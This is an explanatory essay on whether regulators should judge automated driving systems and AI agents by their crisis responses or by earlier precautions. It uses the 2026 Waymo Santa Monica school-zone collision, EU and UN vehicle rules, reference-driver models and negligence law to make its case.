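# Should regulators judge AI systems by their decisions in a crisis or by the precautions taken beforehand?

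## What a regulator can judge, and when

Automated vehicles and AI agents now act for long stretches without a person deciding each move. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions, such as on certain streets in dry weather. An AI agent is a program, usually a language model with access to other software, that carries out tasks such as editing files or making purchases. When either causes damage, a regulator has to decide whether the system was safe enough and whether its maker took enough care. The answers depend a good deal on whether the regulator examines the system's decisions in the crisis or the precautions taken beforehand.

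People disagree about what regulators should judge. Some favor judging the crisis decision, which is what a system does once a specific harm is imminent, such as braking, swerving or stopping a task. Others favor judging precautionary conduct, which is what the system or its developer did before any specific harm was imminent. A third group thinks single incidents matter little, and that regulators should compare the total harm a system causes with the harm caused by human drivers or whatever else the system replaces.

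### The course of a failure

The five stages below follow an imagined case in which a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, hits a pedestrian. They closely match the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), though no law divides such a case in exactly this way.

1. The developer designs and tests the system, and in many countries an authority approves it. The developer also picks the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system has to cope with. Under the EU rules the maker must show that it gave safety acceptable consideration during development. It must also hand over an operating manual listing limits on use, such as a maximum speed or no driving in snow.
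2. The car goes about its ordinary work. It has to keep to safe speeds and distances and obey the traffic rules of the country.
3. A pedestrian steps into the road, and harm becomes imminent. In the EU's vocabulary the car passes from normal operation to emergency operation, which begins with events that require prompt action.
4. The car responds. The rules require it to detect the risk of collision and to brake or steer so as to avoid any collision that was reasonably foreseeable. If every option puts someone's life at risk, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics.
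5. After a collision the car must aim to stop safely, and it may not resume normal driving until its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that it is fit to. The company, and perhaps the authorities, work out what went wrong and what to change.

The crisis test covers the time from when the pedestrian steps out until the impact, while the precaution test covers everything before that, back to the first design documents. Two people can therefore agree on the facts of a collision and still judge it differently, as happened after a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. In the harm record, the collision is one entry in a count that covers many cars and many miles.

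Actions taken after a crash don't fit neatly into either category, crisis decisions or precautions. If a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian who is now lying under it, pulling over to the kerb is a new crisis decision, and a bad one. A software fix that the company releases a month later is a precaution against the next crash.

The EU rules include elements of all three views. They set requirements for emergencies, for ordinary driving and for the maker's own processes, and they define "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A regulator can therefore use all three tests, and the dispute is mostly about which one should decide when their results conflict.

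The stages carry over to software agents with little change. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its customer database and asks it to remove duplicate entries. After weeks of working correctly, the agent misreads an instruction and is about to delete live records. If it goes ahead, somebody has to restore them from a backup, if one exists. The agent's choice to stop or go ahead is the crisis decision, while whether it had permission to delete anything and whether a backup existed are matters of precaution.

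### Where ordinary driving ends and the emergency begins

The crisis test and the precaution test both need a line between "before" and "during". Driving engineers' distinction between operational and tactical functions might supply one. In 2022 the European Commission defined operational functions as those that work over milliseconds, such as steering to stay in a lane or braking for an emerging hazard. Tactical functions work over seconds and include choosing a lane, judging a gap in traffic and overtaking. (Planning the trip falls outside both.) Crisis decisions might then count as operational, and a car's precautions as tactical.

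Speed is the best example in favour of the guess. Suppose two cars pass a row of parked vans, one at 36 km/h and the other at 54. A child steps out 12 metres ahead, and both cars immediately brake at 8 metres per second squared, roughly what good tyres manage on a dry road. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so the slower car stops after about 6 metres. The faster car needs about 14, and hits the child at about 21 km/h. The braking, which is the operational part, is identical in both cars, so the whole difference comes from their speed, a tactical choice made before the child appeared.

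Other cases fit worse. The 2022 definitions already listed two central tasks, monitoring the surroundings and responding to objects, as both operational and tactical. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced those definitions and dropped the time-scales. Under the new definitions, operational functions cover "immediate responsive actions to avoid crashes in critical driving situations", but also the tiny corrections that keep a car in its lane and at a proper distance from other vehicles. Tactical functions cover planning and carrying out manoeuvres, and now explicitly include "choosing the proper speed". Keeping a proper distance is clearly a precaution, yet it counts as operational. Swerving into the next lane to miss a cyclist is a crisis response, but it includes a decision to change lanes, which counts as tactical. The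 engineers' distinction is based on the kind of control the car exercises, which is only loosely related to whether anyone is in danger yet.

A regulator could instead say that a crisis starts when the time to collision falls to a set number of seconds, such as two or three. The 2022 regulation defines time to collision, in the simplest case, as the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, assuming neither changes speed. A car moving at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind a stopped lorry, has two seconds. But the measure doesn't apply to a child behind a van until she moves into the car's path, and people most want to know whether the car should have slowed down in cases like this. The EU rules deal with such cases by requiring caution earlier, "when critical situations could become imminent", but don't specify how much earlier.

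A car's own records may not show when it should have responded to an emergency. EU rules require an automated driving system to log the start and end of every emergency operation, with a timestamp accurate to within a second, but the car's software triggers the entry. If the software never detected a pedestrian, the car would presumably log a collision with no emergency operation before it, and an investigator would have to work out from other evidence when the operation should have begun.

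### Precaution by the car and precaution by the company

"Precaution" has two senses in these debates, and writers often slide from one to the other.

The first is anticipatory behaviour, which is precaution by the system itself. A car shows it by slowing down as it passes an ice-cream van, because a child might run out from behind the van. The EU rules require "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians and cyclists, whether or not something blocks the car's view of them.

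Organisational precautions are those the developer or operator takes, such as testing, limits on use, monitoring and staffing. For example, a company may keep its self-driving cars in the depot when snow is forecast, a precaution in which the cars themselves play no part.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a Bloomberg story from July, reported that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Failing to slow down for a construction zone is a lapse in anticipatory behaviour. Suspending freeway service until the company has a fix is an organisational precaution, though a late one.

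The two kinds of precaution are connected, since a car slows beside an ice-cream van only if its developer built and trained it to. A human driver's reflexes can be separated from their upbringing, but nearly everything an ADS does in a crisis, including emergency braking, follows from engineering finished months earlier. Still, a careless company can produce a cautious car by luck, and even a careful company can ship one that misjudges ice-cream vans, so a regulator needs different evidence for each kind of precaution. It can check anticipatory behaviour by watching the car on a test track or in recorded drives. To check organisational precaution, it needs the company's test reports, staffing plans and minutes of the launch decision.

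### Approval before sale, or certification by the maker

What a regulator can judge also depends on when the law allows it to act. Under type approval, used in the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. No crash has happened at that point, so the authority works from documents and tests.

A regulator can judge a system's decisions as well as its precautions, because it can stage an emergency. In the EU's 2026 tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, testers put an object just past a curve or at the top of a ramp and check that the car stops. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. In another test, an object crosses the car's path to create a high risk of collision.

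In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts afterwards. *OVSC Mission*, a description of NHTSA's compliance office last revised in 2013, states that the agency does not certify vehicles or issue approvals of any kind. Instead, it buys new cars from ordinary dealerships each year and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car appears to fail, NHTSA's engineers investigate and may tell the manufacturer that a recall is needed. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency issues an initial finding of noncompliance, holds a public hearing and then makes a final decision.

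That procedure needs a standard to test against, but no federal standard covers how well an ADS drives. Existing standards cover things such as brakes, lamps and seat belts, so a robotaxi maker certifies the brakes but not how well the ADS uses them. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that it would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and that officials aimed to finish before the end of President Trump's term. As of September, the agency was still preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before an agency proposes anything, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's summary of the department's new national strategy.

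The American plans treat the two kinds of precaution differently. They include binding standards for driving behaviour, but only updated guidance for safety management systems, which are a company's audited processes for finding, reducing and tracking risks. Fischer describes that guidance as voluntary. One likely reason for the difference is that US law requires objective standards, and an objective test is easier to write for a car than for a company's habits.

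In practice, both systems combine approval in advance with oversight afterwards. EU makers must keep reporting safety data once their vehicles are on the road. American makers need permission in advance when a vehicle departs from existing standards, for instance because it has no manual brake pedal. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced one such exemption in 2026, for the robotaxi company Zoox. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under closer oversight than usual. The EU's scheme for fully automated vehicles allows 1,500 registrations of each type a year, but the Commission began lifting that limit in 2026, starting with valet parking.

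### Who does the judging

NHTSA has the widest powers of the American bodies. It writes the federal vehicle standards, investigates suspected safety defects and seeks recalls, which for software usually means an update from the maker. Because no standard for automated driving exists, NHTSA relies mainly on its power over defects. The states control licensing, registration and traffic law, but federal and state oversight overlap because the Department of Transportation, as Fischer reports, regards a traffic violation by an automated vehicle as possible evidence of a defect.

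The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency. *Who We Are and What We Do*, published by the NTSB, describes its job as finding the probable causes of accidents and recommending ways to prevent future ones. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country but only significant events on the roads, so it does not investigate most robotaxi collisions. Its investigations do not determine blame or liability, and it cannot order anyone to act. Christopher Hart, in a presentation he gave while chairing the board, described it as "Not a regulator, can only recommend". It is therefore free to trace a cause as far back as it likes, including to a company's training or a regulator's omissions, without first showing that anyone broke a rule.

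The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is a United Nations body that writes rules and does not investigate crashes. *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), a handbook from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists three treaties that the forum oversees. Those of 1958 and 1998 concern regulations for new vehicles, and the 1997 treaty concerns periodic inspection of vehicles in use. Under the 1958 treaty, a country can accept an approval granted by another country, provided both apply the UN regulation in question, as GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* explains. The treaty also recognises self-certification, the American method, as an alternative to type approval, according to *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from OICA, the international carmakers' association. The United States has nonetheless joined only the 1998 treaty. Both treaties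 matter here because WP.29's 2026 rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have no equivalent of NHTSA, which has set standards and overseen recalls for decades. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises their developers. In California, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can take those who break the law to court. Neither the AI Office nor California approves models before release, and both rely on safety frameworks, the developers' own published rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, sometimes before release, but cannot block a release, so it is more like the NTSB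 than NHTSA.

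## One crash judged both ways: Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing only minor injuries. The crash is useful for comparing the two tests because Waymo has defended how the car braked, while NHTSA has asked how it was driving before it needed to brake.

The fullest official account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary summary based on video from a school surveillance camera and from the car itself. At about 8:30 a.m. the car let out a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. Now empty, it turned left into 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner. The girl got out of the right rear door of her family's car, the fifth in the queue,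 went round to the front and hurried across the road through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was doing 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

The weather was clear and the road dry. The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of an adjacent 15-mph zone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said the girl had crossed away from the guard and outside an available crosswalk.

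According to NHTSA's notice, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB's summary describes the SUV as waiting in the queue. The difference matters a little, because children are likely to get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time.

### The braking

Five days after the crash, Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's summary confirms the initial speed but gives no contact speed. A copy of Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists 6 mph, but that figure also comes from the company.

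Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) presumably describes the same model, an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. The researchers, all at Waymo, concede that no real driver performs at this level, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. A typical parent on the school run would probably have hit her at a higher speed.

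The claim is easy to believe. Suppose the car and the imaginary human both approach at 17 mph and brake at a constant 8 metres per second squared, the same rate as the cars passing the parked vans earlier. The car slows to 6 mph in about 3 metres. The human would reach the same point at 14 mph if they started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car. A computer that monitors every direction could plausibly react that much sooner than an attentive person. If Waymo's figures are right, the car did well by the crisis test.

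But that calculation assumes that the human also arrived at 17 mph. Waymo's post doesn't state the human's approach speed, though the phrase "this same situation" suggests that it was the same as the car's, and so does the company's research. Kusano and colleagues tested how a car responds when another road user does something surprising, and their human model consists of a response time and an evasive manoeuvre. In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and responding to one that has begun, and they use the model to study the response. The 14-mph figure is further evidence, since a driver who had approached at 14 mph could hit her at that speed only by not braking at all.

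So the comparison very likely assumes a human driver going 17 mph. If so, it tests only the crisis decision. It is good evidence that the Waymo braked sooner than a person would have, but it doesn't address whether a careful person would have been driving past that queue at 17 mph.

### The approach

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26001, on 28 January, mainly to examine the car's precautions and whether it "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians. The agency also plans to examine how the system is meant to behave in school zones "and neighboring areas", whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles that use the same generation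 of Waymo's software.

Some critics thought the answer was simple because the car was speeding. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026), an account of a site visit by a writer who generally supports self-driving cars, compared the car's 17 mph with the 15-mph limit in front of the school, but the NTSB has since placed the impact in the 25-mph zone. Newton's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* made the narrower claim that the car was "likely going over the speed limit moments before the crash".

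The car may have been speeding, but the published facts don't show it. Suppose it left the 15-mph zone at exactly 15 mph and began braking 30 feet later at 17. It would have had to accelerate at only about 0.7 metres per second squared, a rate at which a car takes nearly ten seconds to reach 15 mph from rest. It could easily have obeyed both limits. Newton also reports that investigators found no evidence of speeding and concluded that the car had not behaved recklessly. The NTSB's summary contains neither finding and describes all aspects of the crash as still under investigation.

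Even a precise answer about the speed limits would leave most of NHTSA's question open. The car was travelling 8 mph under the limit when it encountered the girl, and that reading fits at least two explanations. The software may have been keeping its speed down because of the school and the queue, which would be a precaution, though perhaps not a sufficient one. Or the car may have just come round a corner and still been accelerating to 25 mph, in which case it may have been taking no special care at all.

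The approaching Waymo probably could not see the girl, because she got out on the far side of her family's Suburban. Any reason to slow down had to come from the setting, such as the hour, the school and the line of cars. That line evidently extended past the end of the 15-mph zone, since the Suburban was standing beyond it.

NHTSA's information request to Waymo covers much of this. The agency asked how the company maps school zones and decides which speed limit applies, and how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children. It asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how many pickups and drop-offs it had made there. It also wanted video of the 30 seconds before contact, with renderings of the car's planned path, its speed, and its predictions of where other road users would go. Other questions were more about the company than the car, such as what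 tests and simulations Waymo had run, what it had changed in the previous three years, and what it planned to change in the next 120 days.

The public copy of Waymo's reply, signed by Matthew Schwall, the company's senior director of safety, includes the questions, but the answers are blank. NHTSA may well have the full version. Outsiders can't tell whether the car's map marked that stretch of 24th Street as a school zone, which limit the car was applying, or whether its software treats a queue outside a school as a sign that children may step out. They also can't tell what speed the car was aiming for, which would help to decide between the two explanations of the 17 mph. The crash report does show that Waymo had chosen to design its system to handle that street at drop-off time, because it lists the car as within its operational design domain.

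### How much a slower approach would have helped

A short calculation gives a sense of what was at stake in the approach speed. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance,

contact speed² = approach speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance.

The last term is the same for every car that brakes equally hard over the same distance. From Waymo's figures, it is 17² − 6² = 253. A car therefore stops short of the girl if its approach speed is below the square root of 253, about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the limit that applied 40 feet earlier, the car would have stopped with about a tenth of the distance to spare. Allowing for a delay before the brakes take effect strengthens the result, because a slower car also travels less far during the delay.

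The same method works for Waymo's hypothetical human driver, assuming that this driver also starts at 17 mph and brakes as hard as the car. The human uses only 17² − 14² = 93 of the 253 units for braking and loses the other 160 by braking late. With the same delay, a slower driver would lose fewer units, in proportion to their speed.

| Approach speed (mph) | Contact speed, braking when the Waymo did | Contact speed, braking with the human's delay |
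|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | just under 25 |
| 20 | 12 | 18 |
| 17 | 6 | 14 |
| 15 | stops short | 11 |
| 12 | stops short | 2 |
| 10 | stops short | stops short |

Both sides can find support in this crash. A human driving at the posted limit of 25 mph would have hit the girl at almost full speed, even if attentive. That supports local parents such as Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, who told Santa Monica Next, in *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, that speeding and distracted human drivers are the more persistent threat to children. But a human passing the queue at 13 mph would have hit her no harder than the Waymo did, and one at 11 mph would have stopped in time. On these assumptions, the Waymo's quicker reaction offset about 4 mph of extra approach speed.

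The 15.9-mph threshold is approximate. "About 17" mph could mean 16.5 to 17.5, which would put the threshold between 15.4 and 16.4. If the contact speed was well under 6 mph, the threshold would be higher. The estimate is also uncertain because real brakes take a moment to reach full force, and because it relies on a contact speed reported by Waymo.

A different approach speed would also have changed the timing. The girl was crossing from the car's left to its right, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost made it across. If the Waymo had driven more slowly from the corner, it would have been further back when she stepped out and might have missed her without an emergency stop. A faster car might already have gone by. The calculation can estimate how slowly a car has to be going when a child steps out at that distance, but because of the timing it can't show what would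 have happened to this girl. The estimate is more useful to a regulator, who has to think about children in general.

It also can't show that 17 mph was careless. Almost any collision with a pedestrian could have been avoided at some lower speed, and few people want cars to drive at walking pace on every street. To fault the car's approach, a critic needs a reason to slow down that was available before the girl appeared.

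### What the critics say, and where the investigations stand

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, thinks there was such a reason. He told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that a careful, competent human would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or would have taken another route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

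Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by an advocate of driving automation, concludes that the objection that Koopman's argument relies on hindsight has little force in this case, because experienced drivers recognise a crossing guard, double-parked cars and visible children as warnings before anything happens. The essay still takes the objection seriously. If every crash becomes proof that the car should have been more careful, no automated car can ever be cleared. Two professional drivers might also pass the same school at different speeds without either being at fault. The essay's conclusion seems right, but it establishes only that some extra caution was due, not how much, and the car may already have been showing some.

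In its post, Waymo presents the reduced impact speed as "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of the system, but doesn't address whether the car should have been going more slowly. The company could fairly add in its defence that the car was well under the posted limit and that a person with the same view would have had no better warning of the girl.

The Waymo's faster reactions also complicate using a careful human as the yardstick for speed, because the car can pass the queue a few miles per hour faster than a human and do no more damage if a child runs out. A regulator who looked only at the result of the braking would allow the company to use the quicker reaction to drive faster. If the regulator instead expected the car to approach as slowly as a careful person would, the quicker reaction would give the child extra protection. The slower speed would cause little inconvenience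 in a case like this one. Covering 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer, and the car had nobody in it.

Others want Waymo to take precautions that don't depend on how its cars drive past schools. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that school districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides at pickup and drop-off times, after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Leaders of Teamsters California, a union that also objects to robotaxis because they threaten drivers' jobs, called on the state to suspend Waymo's operating permit indefinitely. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, made the more modest request that Waymo release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the vehicle.

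Neither federal investigation has produced a public conclusion. The NTSB (case HWY26FH008) has not determined a probable cause, and in June its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page still listed the investigation as ongoing. The board intends to issue safety recommendations. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal on 9 November, mentioned NHTSA's January investigation but reported no outcome.

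## The case for judging the decision in the crisis

Outsiders could check the car's braking in the Santa Monica crash. Two speeds and a formula were enough to show that it had probably reacted quickly, whereas the public still can't tell how Waymo's software treats a queue outside a school. People who favour judging the crisis decision think this is typical. An investigator can compare the speeds and distances recorded in the last seconds before an impact with what the car could physically have done, while the evidence of earlier care is largely the company's own account of its precautions.

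The response is also easy to compare across systems. A tester can put two makers' cars in front of the same dummy child, at the same speed and distance, and see which stops. The response is closely tied to the harm as well. A regulator can calculate how braking half a second late affects the speed of impact, whereas much careless driving hurts nobody, so penalising it requires an estimate of harm that never happened. Finally, paperwork does little to help a company, because even an impressive safety manual written by paid consultants doesn't affect whether the car stops.

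### The model driver in UN Regulation No. 157

No car can avoid every collision, so a regulator needs some way to decide how good a response has to be. One answer is a reference driver, a model of a human driver who faces the same situation as the automated car. The test goes roughly like this:

1. The tester describes a dangerous situation in numbers, such as the speeds of two cars, the gap between them and how fast one is drifting into the other's lane.
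2. A computer simulates the reference driver in that situation.
3. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the tester classes it as preventable. Otherwise it is unpreventable, and an automated car can have the same collision without failing.
4. The automated car faces the same situation, on a track or in simulation. It fails if it has a collision that the reference driver avoided.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains an official version of this approach. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along its lane on motorway-like roads. The original text allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023. One of the regulation's scenarios is the cut-in, in which a car from the next lane suddenly merges in front.

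The regulation's first model driver ignores a neighbouring car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared). The driver treats the gap as dangerous only when the time to collision is below two seconds. It can brake but not swerve.

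Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h, and a car ahead in the next lane, travelling at 30 km/h, drifts into its lane at 1 metre per second. The gap between them closes at 8.3 metres per second. The model driver's response is timed from the moment the other car has drifted more than 0.375 metres.

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Gap used (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.4 | 3.3 |
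| Starting to brake | 0.75 | 6.3 |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Total | 2.55 | 16.5 |

A gap of 16.5 metres therefore separates preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. With a gap of 18 metres, the model driver slows to the other car's speed with about a metre and a half to spare, but with 14 metres it hits the other car while still closing at about 22 km/h.

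The model drivers are only guidance, but the main text has a binding formula for cut-ins, which is slightly stricter in this example. It applies when the intruding car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, provided that the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car must avoid the collision if the time to collision is then more than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

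The automated car must avoid a collision if it has as much time as a car would need when braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. In this case, that is 1.04 seconds, or 8.7 metres. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the intruding car is 1.8 metres wide, the gap would have been about 15 metres when timing began for the model driver. The automated car must therefore avoid some collisions that the model driver would not. The drafters expected this, and noted that a machine might prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

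The model driver's numbers are precise but may not describe a good driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) replaced the human driver's braking with the model's response in 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The model braked in 34 cases, with a median delay of half a second relative to the human, and it braked later than the human in 27 of them. It crashed in three cases where the human had not. In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, but the model's reaction time doesn't depend on that speed.

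Two-thirds of the human drivers were under 35, and the researchers suspect that the group were average drivers or somewhat worse. A competent and careful driver should have done better.

The regulation also offers a second model driver, which predicts where the other car is going and brakes in proportion to the risk. Olleja and colleagues found that it avoided every crash but tended to brake earlier than the humans, by more than two seconds in five cases, and once responded to a car still two lanes away. Any two cars can be compared against the same model, but someone has to choose the model, and that choice affects which crashes a car is blamed for. A regulator who used the first model could excuse crashes that ordinary people avoid, while one who used the second might blame a car for crashes that even a careful person couldn't have prevented.

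### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's researchers criticised fixed reaction times in 2022 because people respond at different speeds in different situations. Their own model, called NIEON, is presumably the unimpaired, attentive driver behind the company's 14-mph figure for Santa Monica. Response time in the model starts when another road user does something surprising, and it is shorter when the evidence of danger builds up faster. The model then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared. The simulation tries braking alone and braking while swerving to either side, and keeps whichever works best. Kusano and colleagues point out that this gives the model an advantage over a person, who has to pick one.

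Scanlon and colleagues tested the model driver on fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, and the researchers simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In 16 cases, the software had to brake or steer urgently because of what someone else did. It avoided 12 of those collisions, while the model driver avoided 10. The software cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver. It did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the model driver's six collisions, it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

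These results are good but limited. The sample is small, and Waymo employees ran the study in Waymo's own simulator. The study covers only software from 2022 and roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. The engineering society SAE scheduled a version of the study by Scanlon and colleagues, with the same figures, for publication in April 2026.

Waymo has used the model as a standard that new software must meet before cars run without a human driver, according to Kusano and colleagues. The software must match or beat the model within each group of similar scenarios, such as one type of conflict with one type of road user, though it need not do so in every scenario.

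Researchers have since tried to improve on these reference drivers. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) proposes a model of how people avoid collisions. Four of its authors worked for Waymo, and the paper discloses that patent applications may cover some of its techniques. A regulator might hesitate to adopt a model that a company it regulates helped to build. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that existing safety benchmarks follow fixed rules and handle only one to three interacting road users. It proposes training a model driver on a large set of human driving data instead.

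### Choosing whom to protect

So far the crisis test has covered only whether a car could have avoided a collision. Some people think it should also cover dilemmas, in which every available action harms someone. They argue that regulators must say whom the car should protect, because otherwise each manufacturer will decide privately, perhaps in favour of the paying passengers.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, tried to find out what the public would want a driverless car to do in a crash. Visitors to a website saw pictures of a car about to crash, often into a group of pedestrians, and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each session had 13 choices. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.6 million decisions from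 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of each preference is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age the difference was 0.49, so people spared the younger group about three times in four. Nearly half a million respondents also answered questions about themselves, and none of the nine preferences reversed with age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. Countries differed more in the strength of their views. According to MIT News, the preference for the young was weaker in an "eastern" cluster that included many Asian countries.

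The respondents chose to play an online game, so they aren't a representative sample, even with 40 million decisions. A popular preference also isn't necessarily a good rule, and the German ethics commission has rejected any weighing of victims by age. Awad and colleagues argue that societies should agree on the principles in advance, however rare the dilemmas are, and that a government that refuses to favour children should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices some. They don't claim that regulators must follow the majority.

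The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that cars will face such choices. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), he argued that the usual examples rest on assumptions in tension with one another. A car going slowly enough to choose between victims can probably avoid hitting anyone, and one going too fast to stop may not have enough control to choose.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that trolley problems are useful even if they never happen. Physicists use a law about ideal gases, although none exist, because it shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real ones. In the same way, an imagined dilemma can show which features of an action matter morally. In one example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing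 him and saving everyone else. If the car's only aim should be to minimise harm, it must accelerate. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, and concludes that the difference between killing people and letting them die matters too.

Another objection is that real driving involves risk, while the outcomes in the imagined dilemmas are known for certain. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk, in which an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. This calculation requires values as well as probabilities, and considering dilemmas helps to settle the values.

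This seems right, but it supports the crisis test less than it first appears to. Suppose a car's software estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will step out from behind a van, and slowing down would delay the passenger by three seconds. Deciding whether to slow down requires weighing an injury against a three-second delay. That is a question about values of the kind Keeling describes, but it arises before anyone is in danger, and far more often than a choice between victims.

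A regulator could also settle many dilemmas with a simple rule that doesn't require ranking people. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk.

### Emergencies of one's own making

Under a long-standing doctrine in negligence law, the sudden-emergency doctrine, a court judges someone who had to act at once by what was reasonable in the emergency, even if a better choice is obvious afterwards. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation*, a New York case from 1941, an armed robber got into a taxi and the driver jumped out while it was moving. The taxi injured a mother and her two children, but the court found that the driver had not been negligent.

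The doctrine does not protect people whose own carelessness caused the emergency. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of US law, someone who acts reasonably once an emergency has begun can still be liable for earlier conduct that produced it. For example, a driver who speeds towards a crossing can be liable for a crash even if he then brakes perfectly. In 2013 Colorado's supreme court told trial judges to stop giving juries a separate instruction on sudden emergencies, partly because it drew attention away from what the driver had done beforehand.

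The allowance for emergencies fits machines badly, because it exists for people who have no time to think, and an automated car's engineers had months. The exception, for people who caused the emergency themselves, fits much better. Reference-driver tests usually have no equivalent, which is a weakness. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their model driver "inherits" the Waymo's speed and everything else it did before the conflict.

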